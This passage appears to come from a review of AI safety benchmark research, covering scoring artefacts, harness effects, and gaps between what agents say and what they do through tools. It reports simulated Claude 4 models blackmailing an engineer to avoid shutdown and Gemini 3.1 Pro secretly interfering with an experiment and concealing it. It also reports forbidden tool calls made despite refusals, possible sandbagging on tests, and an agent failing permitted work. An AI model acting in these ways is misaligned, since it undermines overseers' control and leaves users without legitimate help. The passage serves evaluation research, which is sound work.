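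Gringras concludes that the gap reflects measurement and not a difference in underlying safety. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because format and grader always changed together. Models may actually be less sycophantic when they aren't offered an agreeable option. The questions about AI were meant to show whether the judge was generous, but there were only ten, and the 95% interval for their gap runs from −16 to +15 points. Having people regrade the open answers without seeing the judge's verdicts would be a better check.

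Other scoring choices had large effects too. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by keyword, and switching to a language-model judge changed four of its five exploratory findings. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, the extraction rule counted the pronoun "I" as a choice of option I. Fixing this error reduced the gap between two frameworks from 48 points to 15.

A multiple-choice test can also miss the behaviour of interest altogether. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) makes this point about WMDP, a test of hazardous biological, chemical and cybersecurity knowledge. A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but not whether the model would refuse to share it in open conversation.

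### Opposite changes in single models

On sycophancy, map-reduce barely changed the average, but on the same questions, Opus's share of safe answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. With 500 questions, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of at most about 3 points, so chance can't explain changes of 16.8 and 18.8 points.

The sub-questions each model wrote may be part of the explanation. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions in the sub-questions for half of the items, compared with a quarter for Llama. When Opus mentioned them, 18.7% of its final answers were safe, compared with 46.0% when it didn't. This is only an association, since the items that led Opus to mention the user's views may also have been harder. Llama's gain may not reflect better judgement, because a step that makes a model answer partly at random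 will raise a very low score, as with repeated questioning.

In the study, 14.8% of 46,354 pairs of direct and harness answers flipped between safe and unsafe. But each model answered each item only once per pipeline, with no rerun as a control. Some of those flips would also have happened if the model had been prompted directly twice with the same item.

### What the 0.5% share and the 0.251 reliability mean

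Gringras attributes 0.5% of the variation in results to the harness and 15.1% to the benchmark. The harness can matter despite its small share, because these figures are shares of the variation among single answers, each either safe or unsafe, and most of that variation remains within any one combination of model, harness and benchmark. If map-reduce had lowered safety by 20 points instead of 7.3, the harness's share would still be only about 3%. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst of the four pipelines were 47.5 points apart.

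The benchmark accounts for the larger share mostly because some tests are harder than others. With direct prompts, 90.8% of answers on BBQ were safe, compared with 33.8% on the sycophancy test, a difference that doesn't help a developer choose a harness.

The reliability coefficient runs from 0 to 1, like the one for leaderboards. It estimates how well a model's average over all the benchmarks and pipelines would generalize to others of the same kind. The estimate is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. It covers only five models because Gemini 3 Pro has no valid sycophancy results.

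The estimate also depends heavily on which data are included, and leaving out the sycophancy test raises it to 0.58. The project's website still lists 0.00, calculated before the exclusions, along with the conclusion that safety rankings reverse completely across benchmarks. The newer interval doesn't support so strong a claim, but it does mean that nobody should approve or reject a model based on this average. A composite of other benchmarks might be reliable, and the coefficient doesn't apply to scores on single benchmarks.

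Averages of safety scores have other weaknesses. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues point out in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that benchmarks often duplicate one another and that models may deliberately underperform when they detect a test.

Gringras also reports a conflict of interest in the method. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, built much of the test software, so the prompts and extraction rules may suit it. An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. Excluding Opus from the results shrinks the map-reduce loss from 7.3 to 5.6 points, but the loss remains clear. The small losses with ReAct and the critic are no longer statistically significant. Repeating the study with software built by a different model would be a stronger test.

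### Refusing in words and acting through tools

These benchmarks score only what a model writes, but an agent can also cause harm by calling a tool. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) separates unsafe advice, forbidden calls that the system blocks, and forbidden calls that change something. Giving models tools led to substantially more violations, even on prompts the same models had refused outright as chatbots.

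*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) scored the model's text and its tool calls separately in each run. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, used simulated tools in six fields, such as finance and law. Fixed rules identified forbidden calls, so that score did not depend on a judge's opinion. In 219 runs, the model made a forbidden call but refused in its final reply, even though the system prompt told it to check that every action was authorised. That was about 4% of the runs under that prompt. Many of the requests were deliberately manipulative, so this is not a rate for ordinary use.

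In such a run, the model can refuse after it has already made the call. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the text of the last message, so a model that opened confidential records and then declined to share them counts as refusing in its text but failing in its actions. In a real system, the refusal would come too late to prevent the access.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared how five open models responded to 384 harmful requests in a chat version and a version with tools, using separate runs for each. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

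| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call if refused in chat | Unsafe call if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model was less likely to make an unsafe tool call if it refused the chat version of the request, though the difference was small for Qwen. Some of the gap between the two versions may come from rewording, because the chat requests didn't mention the specific tools named in the other version.

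Command-R looks safest because it seldom acts. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called a tool for 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. A safety test for agents therefore has to include harmless requests.

Yang, Mi and Huang (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, built such a test by varying whether the same task looks risky and whether the agent has permission to do it. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. A score based on the first figure alone would hide how often the agent fails to do permitted work.

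The effect of a harness on compliance with harmful requests also depends on the model it is paired with. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared four GPT models on their own and in five harnesses for scientific work. Some harnesses made a model comply with more harmful requests, while others left compliance about the same or reduced it.

In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, results varied more between harnesses for stronger models than for weaker ones. The counting rule could produce this pattern by itself. A task counts as compromised in a harness if any of four runs causes harm. If the chance of harm is 20% per run in every harness, two harnesses will still give different results for the task 48% of the time. If the chance is 80%, as it might be for a weak model, they will almost always give the same result. Comparing rates of harm per run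 would avoid the problem.

### Safety training in chat and behaviour in agents

One reason for these gaps is that developers have trained models to be safe mainly in conversation. Gringras cites a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which chat-like safety tests failed to detect misalignment that appeared in agentic tasks. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour had used chats without tools. That had been enough for models used mostly in chat, but Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in simulated agentic work, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

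Chat data can still improve agentic behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and tested it in three simulated dilemmas. Training on agentic examples in which the model avoided the harmful action lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the model also explained the ethical reasons in the examples, the rate fell to about 3%, or about 1% with more data. A much smaller set of chats, in which the model advised users facing dilemmas of their own, worked equally well. The content of the training seems to have mattered more than whether it involved tools.

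A good result on an agentic test may not carry over to other agentic situations either. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. To learn how an agent will behave in new situations, evaluators need scenarios that the developer didn't train it on.

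Training a model to be a better agent can weaken its refusals, even if the training tasks are harmless. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), training Gemini 2.0 Flash on ordinary coding tasks raised its success rate on a harmless agent benchmark by 33%. On a test of harmful coding tasks, the trained model completed 28% more and refused 17% less. A model therefore needs a new safety test after such training.

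Recent models still misbehave in some simulations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran 12 models 20 times each in a fictional AI laboratory where the agent had reason to object to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed an intervention once. The other ten models never did, though several often interfered openly.

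Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these rates. They searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another version might have led other models to fail. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output included a suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Ten models showed no concealed interference in 20 runs each, but their true rates could still be as high as 14%. The experiment had no chat version, so it doesn't measure how much of the behaviour is specific to agents.
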